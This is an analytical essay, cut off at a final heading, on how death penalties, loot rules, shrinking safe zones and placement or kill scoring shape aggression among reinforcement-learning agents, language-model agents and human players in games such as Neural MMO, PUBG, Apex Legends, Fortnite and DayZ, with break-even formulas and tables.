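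Designers can also discourage attacks by penalizing shots. In FortAttack, where guards defend a fort against attackers, agents lose points for shots that miss. *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (2020) reports that attackers always won until the designers made the penalty for missing larger for attackers than for guards. The larger penalty raises F, the reward an agent gives up by fighting, for the attackers only.

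Training programs often clip rewards, limiting each one to between −1 and 1, which can accidentally make a small penalty count as much as a large one. In the single-player game Space Fortress, each missile fired originally subtracted 2 points. *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) found that after clipping, the agent could not distinguish the penalty for firing from the penalty for losing its ship, and it failed to learn how to attack.

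In all these games, agents could still earn rewards by attacking successfully. *RLVP* (2026) combines penalties for undesirable steps with a reward for the final outcome. In a test without the outcome reward, agents stopped completing the task in every training run.

### Payment for attacking in groups

The Survivor task in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* has penalties for attacking and dying, but it also rewards agents for attacking together:

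| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Attacking another agent | −0.1 |
| Attacking as part of a group | +1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Eating one item of food | +5 |

Each episode lasted 200 steps and had 160 items of food in the middle of the map. With 230 agents, an average of 227 survived and the agents concentrated on eating. With 630 agents, only 490 survived. Agents close to the food rushed towards it, while those farther away formed groups and attacked others.

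Scarcity is part of the explanation, since the larger population had about 0.25 items of food per agent, compared with 0.7 in the smaller one. But agents with little chance of reaching the food could also earn points directly by attacking in a group, so the experiment can't show whether they would have attacked just to reduce competition.

The step penalty also weakens the penalty for dying. An agent that finds no food and takes part in no attacks loses 0.01 points on every step. If it dies with 150 steps left, it loses 1 point but avoids losing 1.5, so C is −0.5 without discounting. Such an agent would do better to die early, and it has little to lose in a fight. A designer can avoid this by making the death penalty larger than the total step penalty for a whole episode, which is 2 points here.

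### From survival to assigned tasks in Neural MMO

Suarez and colleagues added achievements to the 2021 version of Neural MMO as an alternative to the simple penalty for dying. An agent might receive a small reward for its first piece of armour, a medium one for defeating three other players and a large one for crossing the whole map. It can earn each reward only once per episode.

An achievement for defeating three players limits L, the direct gain from a kill. An agent that wins 80 per cent of its fights, and dies if it loses, has about a 51 per cent chance of defeating three players in a row. After two wins that chance rises to 80 per cent, so the agent has the most reason to take the third fight. A fourth kill would earn nothing, whereas a reward for every kill would give a strong fighter a reason to keep attacking for the whole episode.

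Suarez and colleagues also measured achievements for agents that had not trained on them. Among the hand-written programs, those that only foraged scored 7.56 on small maps and 28.97 on large ones, while those that also fought scored 3.45 and 10.75. The fighters could earn points for defeating players, but the foragers lived much longer and had more time to earn points in other ways. Among the trained agents, fighters scored higher on small maps and foragers scored slightly higher on large ones.

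A reward for survival did not always lead agents to fight. In another experiment, Suarez and colleagues put 128 agents into teams of four with shared rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented attacks between teammates and added a reward for attacking others. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs, a behavior the researchers did not consider very sophisticated.

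Agents in the individual experiments had learned to fight without a reward for attacking, but they could also gain skills and armour. The team experiment used only the food and combat systems. With 32 teams on the map, each surviving team would also gain little when another was eliminated. Both L and B were therefore probably small until the researchers added the extra reward.

The next major version moved away from survival as the goal. *Neural MMO 2.0* argues that a goal this broad tends to favour a few dominant strategies, and that even the best entries in an earlier competition did not use all of the game's systems. The new version lets researchers assign specific tasks, such as reaching a place, obtaining an item or defeating another agent. The 2023 competition scored entries on 63 of these tasks.

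Survival still mattered because dead agents can't complete tasks. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* ranked 86 entries by average lifespan and by the number of tasks their agents completed, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. The correlation doesn't prove that longer lives caused the higher scores, since better agents may have been better at both surviving and completing tasks.

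Explicit rewards for dying could have little effect in comparison. One entrant meant to penalise death, but a coding error gave agents 0.02 points for dying instead. The error seemed to help, and the entry finished fourth. Completing a task earned 3 points in the same scheme, so an agent with even a 1 per cent chance of finishing its task had more to gain by staying alive.

The termination rule mattered more to one of the two winning teams. The organisers' training program stopped each game when fewer than eight agents remained, which saved computing time. The team removed this limit because agents needed the late part of the game to complete difficult tasks. Under the limit, an agent whose kill reduced the population from eight to seven would have lost its chance to finish its own task.

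## Lost inventory: what is dropped and who gets it

A player that dies may be carrying food, weapons or money, and designers have to decide what happens to them. There are three basic rules:

- **Kept.** The player returns with everything it had.
- **Destroyed.** The goods vanish. The cost of dying, C, rises by their value, and nobody else gains anything.
- **Transferred.** The killer takes the goods, or they stay on the ground for anyone to collect, as in the survival game DayZ. C rises as it does when goods vanish, and the direct gain, L, rises by whatever the killer ends up with.

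In Luanti, an open-source engine for block-building games, players keep their items by default when they die, although individual games and mods can change this. They can also respawn immediately with their health and breath restored, usually near where they first entered the world. Dying therefore benefits a badly hurt player who was already heading there.

### The odds a robber needs

Suppose an attacker carries x items, its opponent carries y, and the loser of a fight loses everything. Let τ be the share of the loser's goods that reaches the winner. Counting only the items, the attacker gains τy if it wins and loses x if it doesn't, so attacking pays when its win probability p satisfies

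p > x / (x + τy)

This is the condition from the first section with C = x and L = τy, leaving out the removal benefit B and the reward F given up while fighting.

| Attacker's items | Opponent's items | Share that reaches the winner | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | All | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 | All | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | All | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | Half | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | None | 1.00 (never pays) |

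A player with 2 items should attack one with 10 even if it expects to lose four fights out of five. The richer player has little to gain from that fight and should avoid it unless almost sure to win.

Under full transfer, whatever one player loses the other gains, so nearly every meeting is worth a fight to one of them. Destroying part of the loser's goods can make fighting a bad choice for both. If half the goods are destroyed and two players have 10 items each, both need more than a 67 per cent chance of winning to gain from a fight, so neither should attack if the stronger one wins 60 per cent of their fights. If one player has 2 items and the other has 10, the poorer player needs more than a 29 per cent chance and the richer one more than 91 per cent. Neither gains from a fight if the poorer player's chance of winning is between 9 and 29 per cent.

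When goods fall on the ground, τ also depends on who gets there first. If a bystander grabs an item, the killer gains nothing from it, just as if it had been destroyed, and the bystander has taken no risk to get it. If the victim respawns nearby and recovers some of its goods, C falls too.

A player who dies usually loses time as well as goods. If the delay is as bad for the poorer player as losing another 5 items, the chance of winning it needs to make a fight worthwhile rises from 0.17 to 0.41.

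In a large group, loot also matters more to a killer than reduced competition. All the survivors share the food the victim would have eaten, but the killer may be able to take the victim's whole inventory.

The analysis above covers attacks on a peaceful opponent. Against a rival that is certain to attack, striking first is worth (2p − 1)(x + τy) items more than waiting. With 10 items each and p = 0.6, that is 4 items under full transfer, 2 if the goods are destroyed and 0 if players keep them. Destroying the goods therefore removes the motive for robbery, but a player that expects an attack still has a reason to shoot first.

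### Banks and partial losses

A player with a lot to lose can avoid others or store its items somewhere safe. If a player carrying 10 items stores 8 of them, an opponent carrying 2 needs a 50 per cent chance of winning, instead of 17 per cent, to break even on an attack. Storing items therefore protects them and also makes an attack on the remaining ones less likely.

An attacker can target rich players only if it can tell which ones are rich. In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, agents could see the food, water and health of every agent in view. If inventories are hidden, an attacker has to rely on what players carry on average, unless a player's good armour shows that they are rich.

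Some games take only part of what a player carries. Rodrigues (2026), in *Massively multiplayer browser games on stateless pages and a relational database*, a tutorial for developers, explains the rules of an open-source role-playing game called Naruto! Nigeru. A player that dies there loses a percentage of the money it is carrying:

percentage lost = the smaller of (base + step × level) and a fixed limit

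The administrator chooses the base, the step per level and the limit. If these are 2 per cent, half a percentage point and 20 per cent, a player at level 10 would lose 7 per cent of their money, and players at level 36 and above would lose 20 per cent. Similar formulas set the loss of experience and the chance of losing an ordinary item, which is zero for beginners. The lost money leaves the game, which helps to keep prices meaningful as players earn more.

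Money in the bank is safe, but a player can't deposit more than 90 per cent of its total money, so some is always at risk. By default, a player also drops 5 per cent of the money it is carrying when it runs from a fight.

Fights between players on the map are off by default. When an administrator enables them, the winner takes 10 per cent of the money the loser is carrying and may also take some items. A player that banks as much as it can still carries about 10 per cent of its money, so it loses about 1 per cent of its total per defeat.

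If both sides would lose the same percentage and the winner gets all of it, the percentage doesn't affect the chance of winning needed to break even, leaving aside the effort of fighting, F. Two players with equal purses each need a 50 per cent chance whether the stake is a tenth of their money or all of it. But F stays the same when the stake shrinks, so it matters more in fights over small stakes. With 10 coins each and F worth half a coin, the chance needed is about 53 per cent if the loser forfeits everything and 75 per cent if the loser forfeits a tenth. The milder penalty therefore makes attacking less attractive, even though players lose less by dying.

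Naruto! Nigeru uses a flat percentage for these fights. Giving the killer the graded penalty instead would favour beginners. If both players had equal purses, a beginner risking 2 per cent against a veteran's 20 per cent would need only a 9 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. The game also restricts fights to players at level 15 or above who are within 30 levels of each other.

Other rules make loot harder to keep. A player that kills someone who had not recently attacked it can't enter a town for 30 minutes. During that time it can't bank the stolen money, and others can attack it even if it logs off. Its chance of losing items when defeated also rises by 25 percentage points for a day. The killer therefore faces a higher C while it has more to lose. Rodrigues measured how well the server handled many players at once, but not how these penalties affected players' behaviour.

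### Stealing food in Neural MMO

In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, attackers took one unit of food and one of water for every point of damage they dealt, which Suarez and colleagues describe as an incentive to fight. The table shows what an attacker would gain by killing an agent with full health if the attacker hit on every tick. The last column subtracts the food and water the attacker would use in that time, at one unit of each per tick.

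| Attack | Longest range | Damage per hit | Hits to kill | Net gain of food and of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 1 tile | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Ranged | 2 tiles | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mage | 3 tiles | 1, and the target can't move for two ticks | 10 | 0 |

An attack could benefit the attacker even if the target escaped, because the attacker kept what it had already taken. This should make attacking easier to learn than in Gathering, where the first of the two hits gains the attacker nothing.

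The 10 units of food from a kill equal the yield of two forest tiles, and an empty tile took 40 ticks on average to grow back. The killer's gain depended on the victim's health, not on how much food it carried. If an agent carrying 32 units died from one melee hit, the killer got 10 and the other 22 were lost, so τ was about 0.31. Between two agents with 32 units each, an attacker needs a 0.76 chance of winning to break even on food alone, and permanent death raises that threshold further. An agent that struck first at close range could still exceed it, since one hit was enough to kill.

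Agents earned reward only for staying alive, so stolen supplies were useful only if they prolonged the attacker's life. At a discount factor of 0.99, ten extra ticks are worth 7.8 points to an agent that would otherwise live for 20 more ticks, but only 3.5 to one that would live for 100. Hungry agents therefore had more to gain from theft and less to lose in a fight.

In the 2020 version, agents could carry more food as they became better at foraging. This may have made skilled foragers more attractive targets. Suarez and colleagues suggest that a skilled forager could protect itself by freezing a pursuer with a mage attack and moving away.

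### Weapons, armour and gold

Later versions of Neural MMO added equipment and money. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which 16 teams of eight agents got most of their gold and items by defeating computer-controlled characters. Stronger characters generally gave better items.

A weapon is worth more than its price because it also raises an agent's chance of winning later fights. If that chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent in fights where each side stakes 10 items and the winner takes all, the agent gains 2 more items per fight on average. Early winners can therefore build a lead. The overall winner of the 2022 competition was more aggressive than most entries. Liu and colleagues explain that most teams avoided fights to protect their survival score, which allowed an aggressive team to become much stronger before fighting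 was unavoidable. Better equipment may have been part of that advantage.

According to Neural MMO's *game wiki*, which covers version 2.0, each computer-controlled character starts with a piece of armour, a tool and as many gold coins as its level. An agent has 12 inventory slots. When they are full, it can't loot anything new until it destroys an item, sells one or gives one to a teammate on the same tile. Food has become less valuable as loot because walking onto a single foliage tile completely refills an agent's supply.

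Neither Liu and colleagues nor the wiki specifies where a dead player's items and gold go. If the killer receives them, the slot limit would often reduce τ. For example, a killer with 10 items could take only two from a victim with 12, or slightly more if some were stackable ammunition.

The wiki advises a team to give its gold to an agent it can keep safe, such as one that specialises in healing potions. This makes sense whether a dead agent's gold vanishes or goes to an enemy. Listing an item for sale does not protect it, because the item stays in the seller's inventory until someone buys it.

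### Supplies left on the ground

*WILD-SCAV* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a 3D shooting game in which agents search buildings and open country for limited supplies. In one task, Supply Battle, killed agents respawn but drop some of their supplies, which other agents can collect. An agent can therefore gather supplies faster by killing rivals, and a killed agent can start again with what it has left.

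The paper reports no results from trained agents on Supply Battle. In a cooperative gathering task, four agents collected about 99 of the more than 200 supplies on the map in three minutes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agents tended to stay near their current location rather than explore. If agents in Supply Battle also emptied one area at a time, an agent that arrived late could find more supplies in another agent's inventory than on the ground nearby.

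The researchers also held a competition and list tactics from the leading entries. In Supply Battle, the agents aimed at the nearest enemy, fired, and considered reloading when their ammunition ran low. These tactics don't account for how much either side is carrying. By the loot formula, an agent with a large stock should often spare an opponent with a small one.

Even if a game transfers goods, the reward function may not reflect it. The published code for the gathering task gives an agent 1 point whenever its stock exceeds its previous record, no matter by how much. If a designer used the same reward for Supply Battle, an agent that lost 20 supplies would have to replace them all before it could earn another point, while an agent that picked up 20 at once would earn a single point. Agents trained this way would lose much more reward by dying than they could gain by looting.

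In Fanti's survival environment, a dead agent's items scatter in a small circle around its last position, and agents pick up items by touching them. Since the weapons have a short range, the killer will usually be closest, so τ should be high. But the loot is useless if the kill ends the match, as in Fanti's two-player variants that stopped when one agent was left.

Dropped items can also make a death less harmful to a team. In a dungeon game from *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025), three agents defeat monsters to collect the keys to a locked door. If an agent dies, its keys reappear where it last stood. Each surviving agent earns 100 points when the door opens, and dead agents earn nothing. If the keys vanished instead, one death could prevent the survivors from escaping.

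*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates language-model agents that can "fight" or "rob" one another. An agent's health is also its store of energy. A successful fight removes health points from the target equal to the attacker's physical ability score, and the attacker gets none of them. A successful robbery takes half as many points and gives them to the attacker. To kill a target that has 8 points, an agent with an ability of 8 needs either one successful fight, which gains it nothing, or two successful robberies, which gain it 8 points.

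### Testing the effect of loot

It is still unclear how much of the aggression between trained agents is due to loot. The 2019 Neural MMO paper, the WILD-SCAV paper and the report on the 2022 competition do not include a test that turns off looting and keeps everything else the same.

The closest comparison is from the 2019 paper, in which Suarez and colleagues trained some populations with combat and others with only foraging. The combat-trained populations easily won when the two met where attacks were possible. However, the foragers had never learned to fight or deal with attackers, so they would probably have lost even if damage had transferred no food. In the 2022 competition, each kill also earned half a point, so teams had a reason to attack players who carried nothing.

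Running the same game under all three inventory rules would separate the effects of C and L. Switching from kept to destroyed goods raises only C at first, so attacks on peaceful opponents should become rarer. Switching from destroyed to transferred goods adds L, so attacks should become more common again. If loot causes this increase, agents should mostly attack opponents that carry more than they do.

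## Shrinking play areas

The safe zone of a battle royale game puts pressure on living players by gradually removing the space they could use to avoid each other, whereas a death rule takes effect only when a player dies.

### How the zone closes

In the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds, up to 100 players parachute onto an island, search for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. The safe zone closes in phases:

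1. The game marks a smaller circle inside the current zone.
2. During a warning period the edge stays still, and players can move early or wait.
3. The edge moves inwards until it meets the new circle. Players outside it lose health.
4. The next phase begins with a smaller circle and often a higher rate of damage.

The two circles need not have the same centre. In Fanti's research version, the game draws each centre at random, and the radius reaches zero after the last phase. If the new circle has half the old radius and lies wholly inside the old one, a player at the edge may have to travel up to the old radius to reach it. A player at the old centre never has to move, because the new circle always contains that point. This gives players a reason to occupy the centre early.

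Some designers limit how far the zone can move. Early PUBG patch notes on SteamDB list a 30 per cent cut in the probability that a new zone appears far from the previous centre. They also list a change that makes the final zone close on its own centre instead of a random spot.

The first three columns below come from an older timetable in PUBG Wiki's *Blue Zone*. The last two are calculated from them, starting from an arbitrary 64 survivors.

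| Phase | Diameter of the new circle | Health lost per second outside | Seconds to lose all health | Survivors that would keep crowding constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 742 m | 1% | 100 | 64 |
| 5 | 371 m | 3% | 33 | 16 |
| 6 | 185 m | 5% | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 93 m | 7% | 14 | 1 |
| 8 | 46 m | 9% | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

### Crowding and the cost of retreat

With N players in a circle of radius r, the density is

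N / (πr²)

Halving the radius of the play area quadruples the density of players if nobody dies. A player that moves and sees as before will come across others about four times as often. Deaths reduce the crowding, but three in four players would have to die each time the radius halves to keep the density constant.

The zone also makes avoiding a fight riskier. On open ground, a player that spots a stronger opponent can usually walk away, but at the edge of the zone this may mean leaving safe ground. Under the timetable above, a player loses 10 per cent of its health in ten seconds outside the zone in phase 4, and 90 per cent in phase 8.

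If D is the future reward a player expects to lose by retreating, fighting is better than retreating when

p > (C + F − D) / (B + L + C)

For example, suppose the loss from dying is C = 10 and the benefit of removing an opponent is B = 2, with no direct gain (L = 0) and no reward forgone while fighting (F = 0). A player that can retreat without loss should fight only if its win probability p is above 0.83. If retreating carries a loss of 5, the threshold drops to 0.42.

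A game can crowd agents together or penalize retreat without doing both. A small map with harmless borders is crowded, but agents can retreat into a corner without penalty. In MARL-BattleGrounds, the map stays the same size. Trained teams learned to hide at home until Hawili and colleagues deducted reward from agents for standing in their own team's Red Zone, the strip at that team's end of the map.

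When damage depends on distance from the zone, a player can wait just outside the edge and take fairly little damage. PUBG used this rule until June 2026, when it made damage depend on how long a player has been outside. The developer letter *Blue Zone Revamp* (2026) explains that the change should make it much harder to survive outside for long periods on healing items while preparing an attack from the side.

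### Working backwards from the last circle

Suppose first place earns 10 points and second place earns 6. Two players remain, and the zone will close to nothing, so one will get 10 points and the other 6 even if they avoid each other. A player should fight if p, its chance of winning the fight, is greater than q, its chance of outlasting its opponent without one. A player with more healing items may therefore prefer to avoid a fight, while its opponent should attack.

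With three players left, each would like the other two to fight. Suppose the winner of the first fight comes out injured and has only a 40 per cent chance of winning the final duel. It can expect 7.6 points, the loser gets 5, and the bystander can expect 8.4. If nobody starts a fight and all three are equally good at surviving the zone, each can expect 7. Attacking first is worthwhile only if

7.6p + 5(1 − p) > 7

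so p must be above 0.77. If the winner could recover fully before the duel, the bar would be 0.67.

That second figure is the (N − 1)/N result from the analysis of permanent death. It holds for any set of placement points, provided the survivors have equal chances at the remaining places. In one level of *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal AI models in a shooter, four agents compete to be the last survivor. If only first place counts and the agents are evenly matched in later fights, the first attacker needs a 75 per cent chance of winning the first fight to break even.

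Points for kills reduce the advantage of waiting. Let A_N be the average score for the top N places, V_N the score for place N, and k the points for eliminating an opponent. If the alternative is to avoid fighting altogether, attacking pays when

p > (A_N − V_N) / (A_(N−1) + k − V_N)

The next table uses the placement points from the 2022 NeurIPS Neural MMO challenge. The top eight teams received 10, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points, and the rest received none. The table treats each team as a single player and ignores injuries. In the challenge, a team earned 4 points for killing all eight members of another team.

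| Teams left | p must exceed, no points for kills | p must exceed, 4 points for eliminating a team |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When only placement counts, a team should usually hide until few others are left. With 4 points at stake, even a team that expects to lose most fights has a reason to attack from the start. The odds in the second column are somewhat too low for a team that could wait and collect kills later, since it would also lose those points if it were defeated early.

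The ending is different if players can leave the map. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) describes a competition for AI agents that includes LostSpace, a survival and escape game on a shrinking map. If several players can escape such a map, two survivors can both do well, and avoiding each other remains useful to the end.

Even when the zone closes completely, agents may avoid combat, as Fanti's mostly did.

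### The death fog in Neural MMO

In the NeurIPS challenge, 16 teams of eight agents started around the edges of a 128-by-128-tile map. According to Liu and colleagues, a fog began to close in at tick 240 and advanced one tile every 16 ticks. It damaged agents in proportion to their distance from the safe area.

At that speed, the safe area is half as wide as the map by about tick 752. If all 128 agents were still alive, each would have about 32 tiles, compared with 128 at the start. The fog would reach the centre at around tick 1,264. An agent that moves one tile per tick can easily outrun it, and waiting a tile or two outside the safe area does relatively little damage, so early on the fog mostly affects agents by leaving them less room.

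Teams earned the placement points described in the previous section, plus half a point for each agent they finished off. A team's placement depended on when its last member died, and the number of survivors was used only to break ties. One agent could therefore protect the placement score by hiding while its seven teammates fought. A team could earn at most 10 points for survival and 60 points for finishing off all 120 opponents.

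Most entrants nevertheless played for survival, while realikun, the aggressive entry described earlier, came first in every track. This fits the calculation above, in which points for kills make early attacks worthwhile. But aggression did not work equally well for every entrant. Of the other two leading entries, passerby scored more combat points than doublez, which avoided unnecessary fights, but passerby also took more damage and survived less well. All three had similar total scores.

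The organisers also trained a "coward" bot, using penalties to make an earlier bot more cautious. It never started fights with stronger rivals. It moved quickly to the edges of the map and sniped at opponents as they approached. Being near the fog may have made this easier, since fewer opponents could come from behind.

An earlier competition, the 2022 IJCAI challenge, offers an imperfect comparison. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge, which used version 1.5 of Neural MMO, before version 1.6 introduced the fog.

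| | IJCAI 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | None | From tick 240 |
| Points for outlasting other teams | None | Up to 10 |
| Points for defeating players | 4 for one, 10 for three, 21 for six | 0.5 each, with no cap |
| Other points | Up to 21 each for exploration, foraging and equipment | None |

In the IJCAI challenge, a team earned nothing for further kills once one of its agents had defeated six players, and it kept its points for completed tasks even if all its agents died. In the later challenge, every extra kill and every extra place in the top eight could matter. Version 1.6 also added trading, professions and new equipment. Any difference in fighting between the two competitions could come from these changes as easily as from the fog.

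### Placement and kill points in human games

The designers of Apex Legends, a battle royale game for squads, have moved back and forth between rewarding kills and rewarding placement. After a season of more generous kill rewards, they thought players were "seeking out kills a little too much", Bernal reports in *Apex Legends Season 12 Rank changes*, so they reduced the maximum reward for kills and raised placement points. The next season, they also cut the points for kills by squads that finished below tenth, according to GamesRadar's *Apex Legends Ranked changes hurt solo players the most*.

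According to Sports Illustrated's *Ranked Changes for Apex Legends Season 17 Arsenal*, ranked squads in the 2023 season gained points for finishing in the top ten and lost them for finishing in the bottom ten. Eliminations earned bonuses. After the change, more players were still alive at 15 minutes, and players spent more time idle. EA's *July 2023 Ranked Dev Blog* attributes most of the idle time to hiding and some of it to waiting for the ring, the edge of the safe zone, to close. Some teams stayed outside the ring so that other teams would meet each other first.

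This is expected from the arithmetic when placement counts for more. But Season 17 also introduced new matchmaking, which EA credits with making matches more competitive. More even fights could explain some of the additional survivors, though probably not the hiding.

For Season 18 of *Apex Legends*, the developers increased elimination bonuses and changed the ring. In EA's *July 2023 Ranked Dev AMA* (2023), they admitted that they had "swung too hard" the season before and said they wanted the new ring to discourage passive play. The changes listed in WIN.gg's *Apex Legends Season 18 getting big ring changes* added pressure at some points in a match and removed it at others. The wait before the first ring moved fell from 90 seconds to 75, and damage outside the second ring rose from 3 to 4 per tick. However, the first ring's radius grew by 10 per cent, which lowers density by about 17 per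 cent for the same number of players, and damage outside the fourth ring fell from 20 to 15.

In *Fortnite* tournaments, players fought less in the early game, so many were still alive at the end, sheltering behind structures they had built. Epic Games, which makes the game, tried to make fighting more attractive without changing the zone. Its *Fortnite Competitive Development Update* describes a rule called Siphon, which restored a player's health and shields after they eliminated an opponent. ESN.gg's *Fortnite v8.20 Update Reverts Siphon Mechanics in Core Game Modes* gives the amount as 50 points, and eliminated players also dropped building materials. In the example with three survivors, if the winner of a fight were fully healed, attacking would be worthwhile when the chance of winning was above 0.67, rather than 0.77.

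Epic extended Siphon to its ordinary modes but later withdrew it from them. Engagement had risen among the most skilled 10 per cent of players, while the other 90 per cent were more frustrated and played less. These less skilled players kept meeting skilled opponents who had recovered from their last fight. PC Gamer's *Epic says no to FOV slider in Fortnite, explains Siphon removal* argues that Siphon also did little to change the habits of competitive players. If so, they may have cared less about the extra health than about placing high.

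Professional PUBG leagues award points for both kills and placement. In one week of league play that PUBG Esports (2025) summarises, BB Team led the first day with 70 points, 38 from kills and 32 from placement, even though FaZe Clan had more kills. SLAMG led the second day with 46 kills and 22 placement points.

### A faster zone in PUBG

PUBG's 2026 revision addressed different problems in ranked and ordinary matches. Ranked teams took up positions inside the zone early, and little happened until later fights began. The developers shortened ranked matches from 32 minutes 50 seconds to 30 minutes 10 seconds, made the zones smaller, and made their positions harder to predict.

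Ordinary matches had chaotic fights in phases 5 and 6, even when about as many players were left as in ranked play. Zones were smaller in these phases and the edge moved quickly. Players tended to wait until just before the edge moved, so several teams often rushed to the same place at once. For ordinary matches, PUBG then shortened the warnings, slowed the edge and enlarged the zones from phase 4, but kept the match length at 28 minutes 50 seconds. Encounters therefore depend on when players move as well as on average player density.

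In *PGS 7*, Jisooboy (2026) counted the players alive after ten minutes in every match of the PGS tournament series to see whether the new rules had an effect in professional play. At PGS 7, the first tournament under those rules, the average was lower than at earlier events by 5.4 players in the Final Stage and by about 2 in the Winners and Survival Stages, but slightly higher in the Group Stage.

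Jisooboy suggests that smaller early zones made teams' routes overlap more often. That may be right, but the zone rules were the same in every stage, so they alone can't explain the differences between stages. Teams may have taken more risks in the Final Stage because more was at stake. Jisooboy also notes that maps and teams varied, and that one tournament is a small sample. Another complication is that the same update made bandages and medical kits quicker to use (PUBG, *Patch Notes*, 2026).

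The update also stopped basing the zone's timing on the number of living players in ordinary matches on two smaller maps, Sanhok and Karakin. Basing the timing on that number can limit the removal benefit, because if the zone closes faster after more deaths, survivors soon lose the extra room that each death gives them.

### Kills and placement in PUBG records

A typical PUBG match has long stretches of travel and preparation with short bursts of fighting in between, according to *Moment-to-moment Engagement Prediction through the Eyes of the Observer* (2020). Large public datasets contain more information about how many kills players get than about when they get them. For *Survival of the Fittest in PlayerUnknown's BattleGrounds* (2019), Rokad, Acharya and colleagues analysed 4.5 million records, each with one player's end-of-match totals.

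Most players killed nobody, and those with more kills tended to finish higher. Of all players, 0.37 per cent won without a kill. In a full match of 100, winners make up between 1 per cent of players, if everyone plays alone, and 4 per cent, if everyone plays in fours. Roughly a tenth to a third of winners therefore had no kills. Some of these winners had teammates who did the killing. About 0.11 per cent of all players won without damaging an opponent.

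Data from solo matches would avoid the problem of teammates. *Player Modeling using Behavioral Signals in Competitive Online Games* (2021) uses more than 75,000 such matches, with 1.7 million players, to predict players' ranks.

Walking distance had the strongest correlation with placement, at 0.81, of all the statistics Rokad and colleagues examined. Players who live longer have more time to walk, so the correlation doesn't show that walking helps them survive. Kills are similarly hard to interpret, because a longer life brings more chances to kill and the last survivors often have to fight each other. The records also can't show how much the safe zone contributes, because they include no comparison of matches with and without one.

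## People and language models when death is costly

Unlike agents trained from scratch on reward, people bring ideas about fairness and harm into a game, and language models have learned from much human writing about both. The rules still determine what these players lose by dying and gain by killing, but two players under the same rules may weigh those losses and gains very differently.

### Permanent death in DayZ

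DayZ is a survival shooter set after a zombie outbreak. Up to 64 players share a map of 225 square kilometres and search it for food, water, medicine and weapons. A player who dies loses the character and all its equipment, and starts again on the coast with almost nothing. Anyone who finds the body can loot it. Players have no set teams, but they can talk to anyone within 50 metres, so a stranger can offer a trade sincerely or as a trap.

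In *Good Frustrations*, Allison, Carter and Gibbs analysed 1,704 responses to a January 2014 survey of DayZ players. An earlier study, based on interviews and online discussions, had concluded that permanent death makes players feel more invested in their characters. In the survey, few players mentioned sadness about a lost character. Most of the frustration players described was about losing equipment and the time spent finding it. One player described losing four hours of gathering to a death, and becoming "VERY careful" and paranoid when carrying good loot. Another stopped playing for a couple of weeks after each death.

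Players nevertheless liked the rule. On a five-point scale of how enjoyable they found the consequences of death, 77 per cent chose 4 or 5 and 3 per cent chose 1. Most of those who chose 1 still called permanent death an essential feature. They made an exception for deaths that seemed meaningless, such as those due to bugs. Some players also considered being shot on sight meaningless, often by someone they never saw, because they could learn nothing from it. *Fear, loss and meaningful play* likewise argues that players value permanent death only if it feels meaningful.

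These figures describe people who had already chosen a game with permanent death. People who hate losing everything had probably stopped playing or never started. The respondents were 98.4 per cent male, with an average age of 23, and most answered just after DayZ's developer promoted the survey on Twitter.

### Guilt after a kill

In *Guilt in DayZ*, Carter and Allison used the same survey to study how players felt about killing each other. When asked whether they ever felt bad about it, only 148 of the 1,704 respondents answered "never", while 297 answered "always". About half chose one of the top two points on the scale.

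Carter and Allison then coded a random sample of 250 written answers. Players most often felt bad about unprovoked attacks, and next most often about attacks on people who turned out to be no threat. Many objected to killing new arrivals, who have had no time to find a weapon. Some regretted lying to a player before killing them. Guilt was weaker at military bases, where the best guns are and players expect a fight.

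Carter and Allison argue that players feel guilty about killing partly because they know from experience how much a permanent death hurts. The players' written answers support this only modestly. Relatively few players mentioned what the victim had lost, although those who did thought of the hours spent gathering equipment. Several players felt bad only when the victim had nothing worth taking, which is closer to regretting a kill that gained them nothing than to sympathy.

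Players also excused their kills, most often by blaming the victim or the situation (59 times in the sample). One player said that even a handcuffed, friendly and cooperative prisoner "still needs to die" because the risk of betrayal was too great.

In *Surviving at Any Cost*, Cristofari and Guitton (2014) collected stories that players had posted unprompted on the official DayZ forum. They found 126 posts describing 149 ethically doubtful acts, all of which killed another player's character or put it in mortal danger. The players expressed some guilt about 120 of the acts (81 per cent). They expressed guilt more often when the victim died at once (84 per cent) than when they had left the victim wounded or without supplies (65 per cent).

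Players gave practical reasons for 69 of the acts, such as wanting the victim's possessions, and emotional reasons for 34, such as panic. They reported making amends after 18, for instance by apologising or helping the victim's next character. They reported doing so after 19 per cent of the acts they clearly felt guilty about and 3 per cent of those they did not. This difference is the best evidence in either study that guilt affects later behaviour, but it comes from the players' own accounts.

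Cristofari and Guitton also extracted 60 norms of conduct from 50 forum discussions about right and wrong in the game. The norms largely resembled those of ordinary life, although players regularly robbed and killed one another. The researchers suggest that extreme danger weakens the influence of moral norms on decisions without changing the norms themselves. However, the norms came from a separate selection of discussions, so the researchers were partly comparing what some players did with what other players thought.

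The guilt figure is also probably too high for DayZ players in general. Cristofari and Guitton left out posts that described killing as fun or dismissed ethics as irrelevant to a game. The people who wrote the remaining posts averaged 384 forum posts each, compared with about 30 for other active users. Neither study counted the times a player could have killed someone but decided not to.

### Why fear of death can lead players to shoot or to wait

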